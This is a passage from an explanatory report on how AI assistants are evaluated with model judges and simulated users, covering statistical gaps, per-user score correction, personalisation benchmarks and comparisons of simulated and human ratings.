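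*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a check for a related fault. The tester reverses the scale so that 1 is best, converts the scores back, and compares them with the originals. If the two sets differ more than repeated runs on the original scale do, the judge is responding partly to the numbers themselves, not just to their descriptions.

### When a small gap means something

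A small gap between two assistants' average scores can be due to chance. Suppose one assistant averages 8.3 out of 10 and another averages 8.1, each over 100 conversations, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.2 ± 0.28, which includes zero. A developer would need about 390 conversations per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2, but fewer if both assistants talk to the same simulated users and the developer compares the scores user by user.

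Bunched scores can also make a large difference in quality look small. If nearly all scores lie between 7.5 and 8.5, a gap of 0.2 may be the difference between a mediocre assistant and a good one. It helps to report the spread of the scores alongside the average, and to include a deliberately bad assistant to see how low the judge's scores go.

Percentages can make such gaps look more precise than they are. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a travel planner needs to know about its user. It reports that a planner given a list of the user's interests achieved 97.2% of the performance of one given a detailed browsing history, with scores of 4.20 and 4.32 out of 5. By the same calculation, a planner that knew nothing about the user achieved 53%, with a score of 2.28, and the worst possible plan would achieve 23%, because the scale starts at 1. The first two planners also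 had the user's basic details, which alone were enough for a score of 3.30. The interests therefore added 0.90 points and the browsing history 1.02, so the interests gave about 88% of the extra benefit. This is still a good result for a method that reveals much less about the user. But the judge's scores correlated at only 0.45 to 0.53 with the average of eight people's scores, so even the 0.12-point gap is uncertain.

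Judges are least reliable when the assistants are close. In *GAUGE*, the supervisor prompt ranked the 25 assistant configurations almost as the automatic check did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But for pairs whose success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, it preferred the less successful one 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for pairs further apart. (The 95% interval for the 31% runs from about 12% to 50%.)

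### PersTurnBench: a judge that knows how each user scores

Generic judges predict satisfaction badly partly because people use the scale differently. Some users give a 5 to anything that works, while others reserve it for the best reply they have ever had. PersTurnBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, addresses this by showing the judge how each user has scored before.

The researchers used the human users' conversations from the collection behind *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, which covers four subjects, including travel. The users, all Chinese speakers, afterwards rated every reply from 1 to 5. For scores of 3 or lower, they chose a reason, such as too little detail. The researchers tested their judge on 90 of these users and 6,474 turns.

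To score a user's travel conversations, for example, a model first reads that user's rated conversations about the other three subjects and writes a memory of them. It compares replies that got a 3 with those that got a 4, and 4s with 5s, and notes what made the difference for this user. The memory also records the user's average score, special requirements and favourite format. The judge, Qwen3-8B, then decides whether a new reply is good enough for a 4 and, if so, whether it deserves a 5. Finally, a correction adjusts the scores to the user's habits.

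| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| Best generic judge on each measure | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Reusing the user's score for a similar past turn | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with memory and correction | 0.36 | 0.37 |

A user counts as dissatisfied with a turn if they rated it 3 or lower. An F1 of 0.37 could mean, for example, that the judge missed 63% of these turns and that 63% of the turns it flagged were false alarms.

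The generic judges did even worse than they appear to. In the whole collection, 15.6% of turns were labeled dissatisfied. If the test set has about the same share, a program that labeled every turn dissatisfied would get an F1 of 0.27, and the best generic judge barely beat that.

The method in the second row of the table copies the user's score from a similar past turn. It doesn't judge the new reply, yet its scores correlate with the users' ratings nearly as well as the full method's do. Much of the improvement in correlation therefore seems to come from knowing whether a user is generous or strict. Judging the reply matters more for finding the turns that went wrong, because copying past scores does poorly there.

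To separate the effects of memory, correction and the judge model, the researchers ran a smaller test on 20 users and 1,594 turns.

| Judge | Memory | Correction | Correlation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | None | 0.139 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | None | 0.300 | 0.351 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Mean shift | 0.353 | 0.393 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Rank matching | 0.338 | 0.405 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Yes | Rank matching | 0.398 | 0.412 |
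| GPT-5.4-mini | Yes | Rank matching | 0.421 | 0.416 |

Without a memory, the judge found almost none of the dissatisfied turns. Adding the memory helped by far the most, and the correction helped a little more. The stronger models agreed better with the users overall but were hardly any better at finding dissatisfied turns. None of them is among the best models now, so a current one may do better. Users' ratings probably also depend on things that a transcript doesn't show, such as their mood or what they already knew.

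Wang and colleagues then used the judge to compare seven newer models by replay, on 300 turns from the same users. The models' average scores ranged from 4.43 to 4.81, while the users had given the original replies an average of 4.23. The newer models may well be better, but no user rated their replies, so the judge may also be more lenient towards them. The researchers recommend the benchmark only for screening models before a study with real users. They also note that most participants were students and that all the tasks involved planning.

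### Correcting scores to a user's scale

Mean shift, the simpler of the two corrections, moves a judge's scores up or down until their average matches the user's past average. Suppose the judge gives four turns scores of 5, 5, 4 and 5, which average 4.75, and the user's past average is 3.5. The correction subtracts 1.25 from each score, which gives 3.75, 3.75, 2.75 and 3.75, and rounds the results to 4, 4, 3 and 4. One turn now counts as dissatisfied, where none did before. (The new average is 3.75 and not 3.5 because of the rounding.)

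Rank matching keeps the order of the judge's scores but gives them the same distribution as the user's past ratings. If a fifth of those ratings were 3 or lower, roughly the lowest-scoring fifth of the new turns will also end up at 3 or lower and count as unsatisfactory.

Both corrections can erase the difference between two assistants if a developer applies them to each assistant separately. Suppose a second assistant gets 4, 4, 3 and 4 from the same judge on the same turns. Its average is 3.75, so the correction subtracts 0.25, and the scores round back to 4, 4, 3 and 4. The first assistant's original scores were a full point higher on every turn, but its corrected scores are the same. PersTurnBench avoids this by calculating the conversion from a set of reference turns and applying it to every assistant.

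Both corrections also assume that past ratings predict future ones reasonably well. If a user was unhappy with a poor assistant last year, the correction will lower the scores of a better one this year. Wang and colleagues expect the assumption to hold best within one kind of task.

### Higher averages with more dissatisfied users

The average score can rise even as more turns are rated unsatisfactory, because many excellent replies can outweigh a few bad ones. Suppose the old version of an assistant gets a 4 on each of ten turns. The new version gives bolder answers and gets a 5 on eight turns and a 2 on two. The average rises from 4.0 to 4.4, but the share of unsatisfactory turns rises from zero to 20%. Whether the new version is better depends on how much harm a bad reply does, so it may be the better choice for picking a restaurant but probably isn't for questions about a drug dose.

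In PersTurnBench, GPT-5.5 had a higher average score than Claude Opus 4.7 (4.69 against 4.64) but also more dissatisfied turns (17 of 300, or 5.7%, against 14 of 300, or 4.7%). This illustrates how the two measures can rank models differently, but it isn't evidence that either model is better, because the counts differ by only three turns and the intervals for the averages overlap. Developers should report both the average and the percentage of dissatisfied turns, along with the total number of turns.

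The share of dissatisfied turns depends entirely on where the judge draws the line between a 3 and a 4, so a slightly more lenient judge can score most of the dissatisfied turns high enough that they no longer count.

### Whether better rubrics, checklists and panels help

Adding examples to a rubric seems to help some judges. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had judges score essays separately on each criterion, with and without three sample essays and more context in the rubric. For word choice in one set of essays, these additions raised GPT-4o's rank agreement with human markers from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.55 to 0.51. A developer therefore has to test a new rubric with the judge that will use it.

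Clarifying a rubric may make AI judges agree more with one another but not with experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models score texts, found the parts of the rubrics on which the models disagreed most, and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those parts. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the models rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and casual chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance, which makes this negative result more convincing than most.

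A checklist replaces the scale with yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the plan fit the budget?" This makes judges more consistent, but the scores depend heavily on which questions are chosen. In the security test by Asgari and colleagues, a report had to pass every check. With six handwritten checks, 95.8% of the correct reports passed and every flawed one failed. With twelve checks written by Claude Opus, every flawed report still failed, but only 4.2% of the correct ones passed, mostly because the checks required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problem. A model-written checklist for trip plans might similarly fail every plan without a packing list.

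A long checklist can reject many good replies even when each question is reasonable. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good replies, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good replies pass them all. For one set of model-written checks, allowing one failure raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. After a model repeatedly reviewed a handwritten checklist, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%, because the model kept adding requirements. These tests concern accuracy. A satisfaction checklist has the further problem that a user may forgive one failed item and not another.

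Panels of judges help less than their size suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Under the formula used earlier for several turns of one conversation, nine such judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. On one dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member was right 84.2% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a different panel of ten was worth about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed.

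Unlike those two studies, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used rating scales. It took the median score of three or four judges on seven sets of ratings, and the median was not clearly more accurate than the best single judge on any of them. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the judges share, so if every judge scores a point too high, the panel's score will be a point too high as well.

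A panel still protects a developer from relying on one unusually bad judge, and disagreement within it can show which conversations a person should read. But a developer with human ratings for even a modest sample of conversations can find the judge that best matches those ratings and use it alone, which costs less.

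## Scoring how well replies suit a particular person

A helpfulness rubric applies the same criteria to every user. If the nurse from the earlier examples asks where to eat in New York, a list of ten well-reviewed restaurants may earn a 5 even if none of them serves the Mexican or Indian food she likes. To detect this, a developer can give the judge the user's profile and ask it to score personalisation, which is how well a reply fits that user's preferences and circumstances.

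### A simulated user and a judge with the same profile

Zhao, Vania and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaLens*, built a test of this kind with 1,500 profiles and 111 tasks, such as booking a restaurant. The age, gender and other demographic details in each profile come from a dataset about real people. A language model then invented matching preferences in up to 20 areas, such as music and travel, and wrote summaries of what the user had supposedly asked assistants for in the past. The test has three steps:

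1. One model plays the user. It receives the profile, a task and a situation, such as the user's location and the time of day.
2. The assistant, which may see some of this information or none of it, talks to the simulated user until the user decides that the task is complete. The cap is 20 turns, or 30 for tasks that span several areas.
3. A second model, the judge, reads the conversation, the profile and the task. It decides whether the assistant completed the task and scores personalisation from 1 to 4.

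Zhao and colleagues used 50 of the profiles, which gave about 4,100 combinations of user and task. The seven assistants, all now old, completed 89–96% of the tasks that covered a single area but averaged only 1.9 to 2.3 for personalisation. The researchers then varied the information about the user that they gave to one assistant, Claude 3 Sonnet.

| What the assistant had | Personalisation, one area | Personalisation, several areas |
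|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 2.16 | 2.08 |
| Instructions to personalise | 2.13 | 2.01 |
| Instructions and demographic details | 2.16 | 2.05 |
| Instructions and the situation | 2.20 | 2.06 |
| Instructions and summaries of past requests | 2.59 | 2.32 |
| Instructions and all of the above | 2.57 | 2.31 |

Telling the assistant to personalise its replies didn't raise the score, and demographic details hardly helped. Only the summaries of past requests clearly raised it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers should give assistants a good memory of past interactions before they work on fixed profiles. That may be right, but the test is biased towards this conclusion because a model wrote the summaries from the same preferences that the judge uses for scoring. (The ideal responses in *AI PERSONA* were circular in a similar way.) A real user's history would also include requests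 that don't reflect their own preferences, such as presents for other people and plans they never carried out.

The score also depends on the task. Assistants scored higher when they recommended books or music than when they sent messages, probably because there is little to personalise in a request like "tell Sam I'm ten minutes late". Adding more messaging tasks to a test will therefore lower every assistant's average.

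To check the judge, three annotators scored 100 conversations using the same guidelines. The judge's agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for task completion but only 0.52 for personalisation. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.75 on personalisation, so people can apply the scale fairly consistently, and the judge applied it somewhat differently. The 0.52 and 0.75 come from different versions of kappa, so the gap between them is approximate. Zhao and colleagues treat these results as support for their judge, although its agreement with the annotators was lowest, out of six measures, on personalisation, which the benchmark was built to measure.

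### How well judges agree with people who read the same profile

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) was an early warning about such judges. Researchers kept using them, often without checking their reliability. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Seventeen used model judges, and only ten of those tested them. Most of the others checked whether a model could reproduce text that real users had written, which gives no credit for a reply the user would have preferred. Only two of the 31 ran studies with real end users.

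When researchers compare judges with people, the agreement can be very high. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each with a list of points that a good answer should cover for the user who asked. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply to each question that covered the points and another that deliberately avoided them. Annotators scored the first reply about 4.9 out of 5 for covering the points and the second about 1.5, on average. Qwen2.5-32B, acting as a judge with the same list, agreed with the annotators about which reply was better in 2,758 pairs (97.5%). It chose the opposite reply in only nine, and most of the other disagreements were ties.

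This was an easy test, since the annotators preferred the reply written to fit the user in all but three of the 2,830 pairs. The judge and the annotators also had a list of what the user wanted, so they didn't have to work it out.

Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, used profiles written as short biographies instead of lists. A model wrote these from people's posts on the social network Bluesky, and each was paired with real questions from URS Bench, a collection of requests to chatbots. In 419 comparisons, nine graduate students read a profile and chose the more personalised and useful reply. The judge agreed with the majority in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80. A second judge from another developer ranked the tested models in nearly the same order (ρ = 0.945), although its scores differed by about a point.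 But the questions and the profiles came from different people, so nobody could say from their own experience whether a reply suited them.

Itzhak and colleagues tested agreement in a more difficult setting. They studied "vibe-testing", in which people try out a model on their own tasks and judge it by their own standards. Of the 51 mostly technical volunteers they surveyed, 82% had done this, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Six graduate students checked the judges in the programming experiment described earlier by comparing answers from the point of view of an invented beginner or advanced developer. On the original problems, the students agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the judges 89% of the time. Agreement was lower on problems rewritten to suit the user.

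Only eight of the 32 comparisons used rewritten problems, too few to show whether the judges really did worse on them. The replies to those problems were also longer and harder to compare. The 89% may be too high because the researchers included only comparisons on which at least two judges agreed. The students were playing invented users, so even the weaker result doesn't show how well a judge predicts what someone wants for themselves.

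### What happened when researchers asked the users

Balepur and colleagues used MyScholarQA, an assistant that writes reports on scientific literature, to test a judge against real users. The user selects some papers, and the assistant infers a profile of the user's knowledge, methods and opinions from them. When the user asks a question, the assistant suggests ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on evaluation metrics. The user approves or edits these suggestions, and the assistant writes the report.

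The researchers first ran the usual kind of test on MyScholarQA, with sets of published papers standing in for users and a model as the judge. The best profile-writing model's statements were consistent with the papers 97% of the time. The judge preferred personalised suggestions to generic ones in 91–95% of cases, and MyScholarQA's reports beat those of all five rival systems on three of five measures.

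Then 21 computer scientists each spent 90 minutes with the assistant, using their own papers and questions. They made 1,044 judgements and liked 73% of what they saw. One of the researchers sorted the complaints by cause, and a second checked a sample. The table shows the nine most common faults.

| Output | What was wrong with it | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't match the user's field | 27.6% |
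| Profile | A claim about the user in general that fits only some of the papers | 17.9% |
| Profile | A habit that everyone in the field shares | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast, such as "you are X, not Y" | 12.2% |
| Suggestion | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Suggestion | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong format or style | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignored part of an approved suggestion | 22.8% |

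According to Balepur and colleagues, the measures in the first test detected none of these faults. Some of the less common complaints would be hard to detect without asking the user. For example, participants objected to true but unimportant statements about themselves and rejected some suggestions because they didn't trust the assistant to carry them out.

An earlier study with five people also suggests that the judge overvalued personalisation. The participants liked around 60% of suggestions, whether personalised or generic, while the judge nearly always preferred the personalised ones. The results aren't directly comparable, because someone can like both suggestions and still prefer one, and the five people used an early version of the assistant.

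The researchers also tested whether judges could have predicted the complaints. They matched each output a participant disliked with two the same person liked, one chosen at random and one as similar as possible in style. Four judges received the information the participant had seen, a definition of the fault and six examples, and then predicted whether the person had liked each output. Always answering "liked" would be right 67% of the time, since two out of three outputs were liked, and none of the judges did significantly better.

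The judges' predictions may still have been useful. Suppose a judge correctly flags 60% of the outputs a user disliked and wrongly flags 30% of those the user liked. Its accuracy is (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.70) / 3, or 67%, the same as the program's. But the user disliked half of the outputs it flags, compared with a third of all outputs, so it could help a developer decide what to check first, though it would be a poor replacement for the user's own verdict.

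The study covers one assistant, one kind of task and one profession. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt or judge might do better, although giving the judges more examples made little difference. They think a model trained on many more ratings might succeed. (PersTurnBench found that even a modest number of a user's past ratings helps.) The participants had to guess how useful a report would be in their work, so their verdicts were imperfect too.

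### Applying a profile and having the right one

These results are compatible because they come from different tests. When a judge agrees closely with annotators who read the same profile, this shows that the judge can apply the profile as people would. Comparing the judge with the user also tests whether the profile describes what the user wants.

Suppose the nurse asks what to do on a rainy afternoon, and one of two replies suggests a museum of medical history. The judge and all the annotators might choose that reply because her profile says she is a nurse. They would agree perfectly but could still be wrong about what she wants, since she might prefer a week without thinking about hospitals.

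When the profile is poor, improving the judge hardly helps. Suppose a profile correctly indicates which of two replies the user would prefer in 70% of cases, and the judge applies the profile correctly in 95% of cases. The judge then picks the user's preferred reply in 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 68%, of cases. A judge that never misread the profile would raise this only to 70%.

*Personalized RewardBench* provides evidence for this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right reply in 98–99% of pairs when given the list of points the user wanted, and in 72–76% when given no information about the user. Giving judges the user's past questions as a raw profile made them less accurate than giving them no profile. When another model first used those questions to predict what the user would want covered, the judges were at least as accurate as with no profile, and often more so. The difficult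 step is therefore working out what someone wants now from what they did before. Ma and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training, because most models that score replies were not trained to use a profile.

A profile can also be accurate but contain nothing relevant to the user's question. Li and colleagues checked 1,288 claims in their Bluesky profiles against the original posts, which supported 88% of them. Yet nearly a third of the profiles contained no words related to music. A judge with one of those profiles would have to guess which of two songs the user would like, probably from age or nationality.

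If this explanation is right, judges should do better when users write down what they want from a particular reply. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), eight students wrote 144 profiles for 12 questions and then rated replies to their own profiles. The students and the judge broadly agreed that, on average, a model trained to use profiles tailored its replies better than one without that training. But the judge agreed with two of the researchers only 62% of the time about which of two individual replies was better tailored, or whether they tied. Each student also wrote three profiles for the same question, so the profiles can't all have described what that student really wanted.

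A developer testing with real people can reduce the problem by letting them correct their profiles first, as MyScholarQA does. Nobody can correct an invented user's profile, so the test can show only whether the assistant follows it.

### Swapping the profile

Even a judge that has a profile may base most of its score on how good the reply is in general. A developer can check this by having the judge score the same replies three times, changing only the profile. These numbers are invented:

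| Profile given to the judge | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 8.2 |
| A stranger's | 7.9 |
| None | 7.8 |

The replies score 7.8 when the judge knows nothing about the user. Giving the judge a stranger's profile raises the score by 0.1, and replacing it with the user's own profile raises it by another 0.3. If the developer publishes 8.2 as a personalisation score, readers will probably assume that the assistant tailors its replies well, but 7.9 of those points have nothing to do with the particular user.

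Scores from URS Bench show that this can happen. Qwen3 14B averaged 7.82 out of 10 from a judge that had the user's profile, although the model was never given it. After Li and colleagues trained the model on data made from realistic profiles, it averaged 7.88. The smaller Qwen3 8B improved much more, from 5.59 to 7.27, but the researchers note that training often made replies more fluent as well as more tailored. Swapping the judge's profile would help separate the two effects, because fluency should raise the score whichever profile the judge has.

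In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on judges of search results, giving some of them deliberately unsuitable profiles. One, for example, played a nightclub interior designer while judging documents about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing. Across six models, the scores mostly stayed close to those of a judge without a profile. The profiles made judges somewhat stricter or more lenient but rarely reversed a verdict. This is reassuring for search, where a document's relevance shouldn't depend much on who judges it, but it also means that adding a profile to the prompt may have little effect on a judge's scores when the aim is to measure personalisation.

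If replies score about the same against the user's profile as against a stranger's, the assistant may not have tailored them, the judge may not have used the profile, or the questions may have left nothing to tailor. To test the judge, the developer can add a reply that clearly conflicts with the profile, such as one recommending a steakhouse to a vegetarian. If that reply still gets a high score, the judge is not using the profile properly. A stranger very similar to the user will hide the effect of tailoring and an absurdly different one will exaggerate it, so it is better to pick several strangers at random from the other profiles in the test.

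A fuller version also swaps the replies. Suppose the assistant answers the same question for the nurse and for a student, and the judge scores both replies with both profiles:

| | Judged with the nurse's profile | Judged with the student's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Reply written for the nurse | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Reply written for the student | 7.7 | 8.0 |

The replies average 8.1 with the profile they were written for and 7.8 with the other one, so tailoring adds 0.3 points. If one reply is better overall, or one profile makes the judge more lenient, both averages change equally and the difference stays the same. If the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1 point, the developer needs about 90 questions for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3.

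### Replies that parade the profile

A reply can pass the swap test by mentioning the profile without using it. Suppose the nurse asks for a restaurant near her hotel. One assistant writes, "As a busy nurse who loves Mexican food and is travelling with your sister, you deserve a treat!" then lists the same ten restaurants it gives everyone. Another recommends a quiet Mexican restaurant two streets away and doesn't mention the profile. The first reply will probably score higher with the nurse's profile than with a stranger's, even though only the second is more useful to her than to a stranger.

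To check whether the judge rewards a reply for merely repeating the user's profile, the developer can delete the phrases that do so and have the judge score the reply again. If the score falls from 8.4 to 7.8, the judge was giving 0.6 points for the repetition alone, because the recommendations haven't changed. Some users may like seeing their details mentioned and others may find it irritating, so the developer would have to ask them whether it deserves any credit.

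Li and colleagues found that models trained on profiles sometimes used them when they were irrelevant to the question. One model answered a question about hazardous incidents by referring to the user's interest in *Barbie* and the anime series *Tamako Market*. When several profiles contributed to one answer, irrelevant personal details sometimes remained in the final text.

Personalisation can also make an assistant's suggestions less relevant to the question. In the MyScholarQA study, the judge marked 16–28% of the personalised suggestions as conflicting with what the user had asked, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 7–11% of the generic ones. When the same judge was shown the user's profile and asked to choose, it chose the personalised suggestions more than 90% of the time. A developer who looked only at that win rate would miss the conflicts, which resemble the participants'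 complaints about suggestions that strayed too far from the question.

For this reason, it is better to report personalisation and quality separately. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues did so for their model trained to use profiles. On one set of questions, it won 55.8% of comparisons on personalisation and lost 19.2%, but on quality it won 25.4% and lost 49.4%. The researchers also combined the measures. Leaving out ties, the model won 74.4% of comparisons on personalisation and 34.0% on quality. They rescaled these figures so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1, which gives 0.49 and −0.32, and averaged them to get 0.08. This positive score suggests that the model improved, although the judge preferred the other model's answers on quality almost twice as often.

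The rubric can also discourage replies that mention profile details just for show, by limiting credit to details that change the advice in a way that helps with the request. It should still allow full marks for a reply that doesn't use the profile, because some questions, such as one about a chemical spill, have the same correct answer for a nurse and a student.

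## How closely simulated scores match people's scores

Suppose people give two assistants average ratings of 7 and 6, and simulated users give them 9 and 8. The simulated users ranked the assistants correctly but overstated satisfaction by two points. Even if both averages matched, the simulated users might still be wrong about which individuals were pleased. A simulator can therefore rank assistants correctly without accurately estimating average satisfaction, and can do both without reliably predicting one person's reaction.

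Three studies collected enough conversations with people to test how closely simulated scores match people's scores. The first compared ratings of nine assistants and found fairly close agreement. The other two focused on how often a single assistant completed its tasks and found large gaps.

### Ratings of tutors and writing assistants

For *SimulatorArena*, 107 online workers held 909 conversations with nine assistants, all now old. In 450 conversations the assistant tutored the worker on a maths problem, and in the other 459 it helped write an email or letter, a blog post or a creative piece. The workers chose their own problems and topics, talked for more than 20 minutes on average, and then rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

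GPT-4o then played each worker in a new conversation with the same assistant on the same task, and a separate GPT-4o judge rated the assistant on the same scale. The basic simulator received the task and some background, and reasoned before writing each message. A better simulator also received a profile that GPT-4o had extracted from the worker's real conversation. The profile could include what the worker knew or wanted and nearly 30 traits of writing and interaction, such as how often the worker asked for clarification. The best profile for tutoring tasks described only how the worker interacted, while the best one for writing tasks included everything.

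These profiles raised the rank correlation with people's ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. The full profile may not be necessary for writing. Giving the basic simulator only a range of message lengths, also taken from the real conversation, raised the correlation to 0.71 for writing, but only to 0.66 for tutoring.

A simulator that sounds more human doesn't necessarily give more accurate scores. The tutoring simulator whose conversations GPT-4o found hardest to tell from real ones had a correlation of only 0.63.

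A simulated conversation with a profile cost about $0.10, compared with $5.33 for a human tutoring conversation and $6.50 for a human writing conversation. But the saving depends on reusing the method, because the researchers spent around $50,000 on running models across all their experiments and only around $10,000 on collecting the human conversations. Much of the $50,000 went on comparing methods, which a developer who adopts the best one wouldn't have to repeat.

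### What the correlations describe

The figures of 0.77 and 0.70 are correlations between group averages, not individual ratings. Each of the 27 groups contains one assistant's conversations at one of three difficulty levels or, for writing, on one of three document types. *SimulatorArena* also reports the correlations for single conversations and for whole assistants.

| Rank correlation over | Tutoring, basic | Tutoring, with profile | Writing, basic | Writing, with profile |
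|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations (427 and 459) | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

(The tutoring figures leave out 23 conversations that ended after one turn, mostly because the tutor gave away the solution.)

Averages agree better than single ratings because much of the noise cancels out. If ratings of the same assistant have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 16 ratings, about the size of one group, has a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

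Grouping by difficulty or document type can also raise the correlation without helping to compare assistants. If people are less satisfied when they work on hard problems, a simulator that has learned this will have a higher correlation, even if it can't tell a good tutor from a bad one. The bottom row is the relevant one for a developer choosing between assistants. In that row, the basic simulator already ranked the tutors almost perfectly, but the ranking of the writing assistants was poor even with the best profile.

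None of these figures is very precise. With 27 groups, the 95% interval for 0.77 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.89, and with nine assistants, the interval for 0.37 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The improvement over the basic simulator is better supported than these wide intervals suggest, because both simulators were compared with the same human ratings. The improvement was statistically significant for both tasks in a test that accounts for this.

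### Real people in the customer's place

The other two studies use τ-bench, the set of customer service tasks mentioned earlier, with 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer and follows written instructions. One customer, for example, has to exchange a desk lamp for the cheapest one available, put any price difference on a gift card, and find out how much money will come back. The assistant doesn't see these instructions. It has the company's policies and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings.

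At the end of a τ-bench conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks whether the assistant's replies contained the information the customer needed. The task counts as a success only if both are right, so τ-bench measures task success rather than satisfaction. According to Chen, the standard prompt instructs the simulated customer to reveal information gradually and not to make anything up.

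Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States. Three separate groups each worked through all 165 tasks with GPT-5.2 as the assistant, for a total of 495 conversations. Participants filled in a survey after each conversation about the outcome, the assistant's efficiency, how human it seemed, and whether they would use it again. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

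They summarised the results in the User-Sim Index, a score from 0 to 100 that averages six measures of how closely a simulator matches people. Four of these concern behaviour. For each type of behaviour, with a rate of M for the simulator and H for people, the score is:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, so its politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. The fifth measure compares survey answers, and the sixth compares success rates on easy and hard tasks. The table shows scores for the best simulator and for people, whose scores come from comparing the three groups with one another.

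| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How much information comes early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Success rates at each level of difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

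The survey row matters most for measuring satisfaction. No general-purpose model scored above 78.3 on it, so switching between them won't close the gap with people. The overall index can also mislead someone who cares mainly about task success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's success rates as closely as the groups of people matched one another, but its index was only 60.3 because its messages were so unlike people's.

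### How the simulated customers behaved

People wrote much less than the simulated customers. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the assistant asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human participant typed just the name and postcode, got an authentication error, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, wrote that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

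GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and was more than twice as likely to suggest a different approach. When the assistant opened the wrong booking in an airline task, the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised, asked for help, and told the assistant to add the bags to the wrong booking.

This may be why the assistant completed more tasks with most general-purpose models (up to 77.8%) than with people (63.6%). With the four models trained to imitate users or people, it completed fewer tasks than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think these models were bad at following the instructions. An unrealistic simulator can therefore produce a success rate that is too high, too low or about right by chance.

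### Ratings, automatic scores and a failed prompt

Zhou, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey for the same conversations that people had rated. Its ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale's range on how human the assistant seemed, by 21% on using the assistant again, and by 18% overall, or about 0.7 of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings were slightly lower than people's on whether the assistant had completed the task.

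τ-bench's automatic score is no substitute for these ratings. As mentioned earlier, its verdicts often conflicted with the participants' own. The link between the two was weak, at 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people gave almost the same survey ratings to conversations that the program passed and failed. Some of the disagreement may be the participants' fault, since a customer can believe that an exchange went through when the assistant ordered the wrong lamp. Some may also come from known errors in the tasks. But a simulator that reproduces τ-bench success rates perfectly might still be a poor guide to satisfaction.

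The researchers also tried to correct the simulated customer's behaviour by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tested the prompt on 50 tasks.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
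| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
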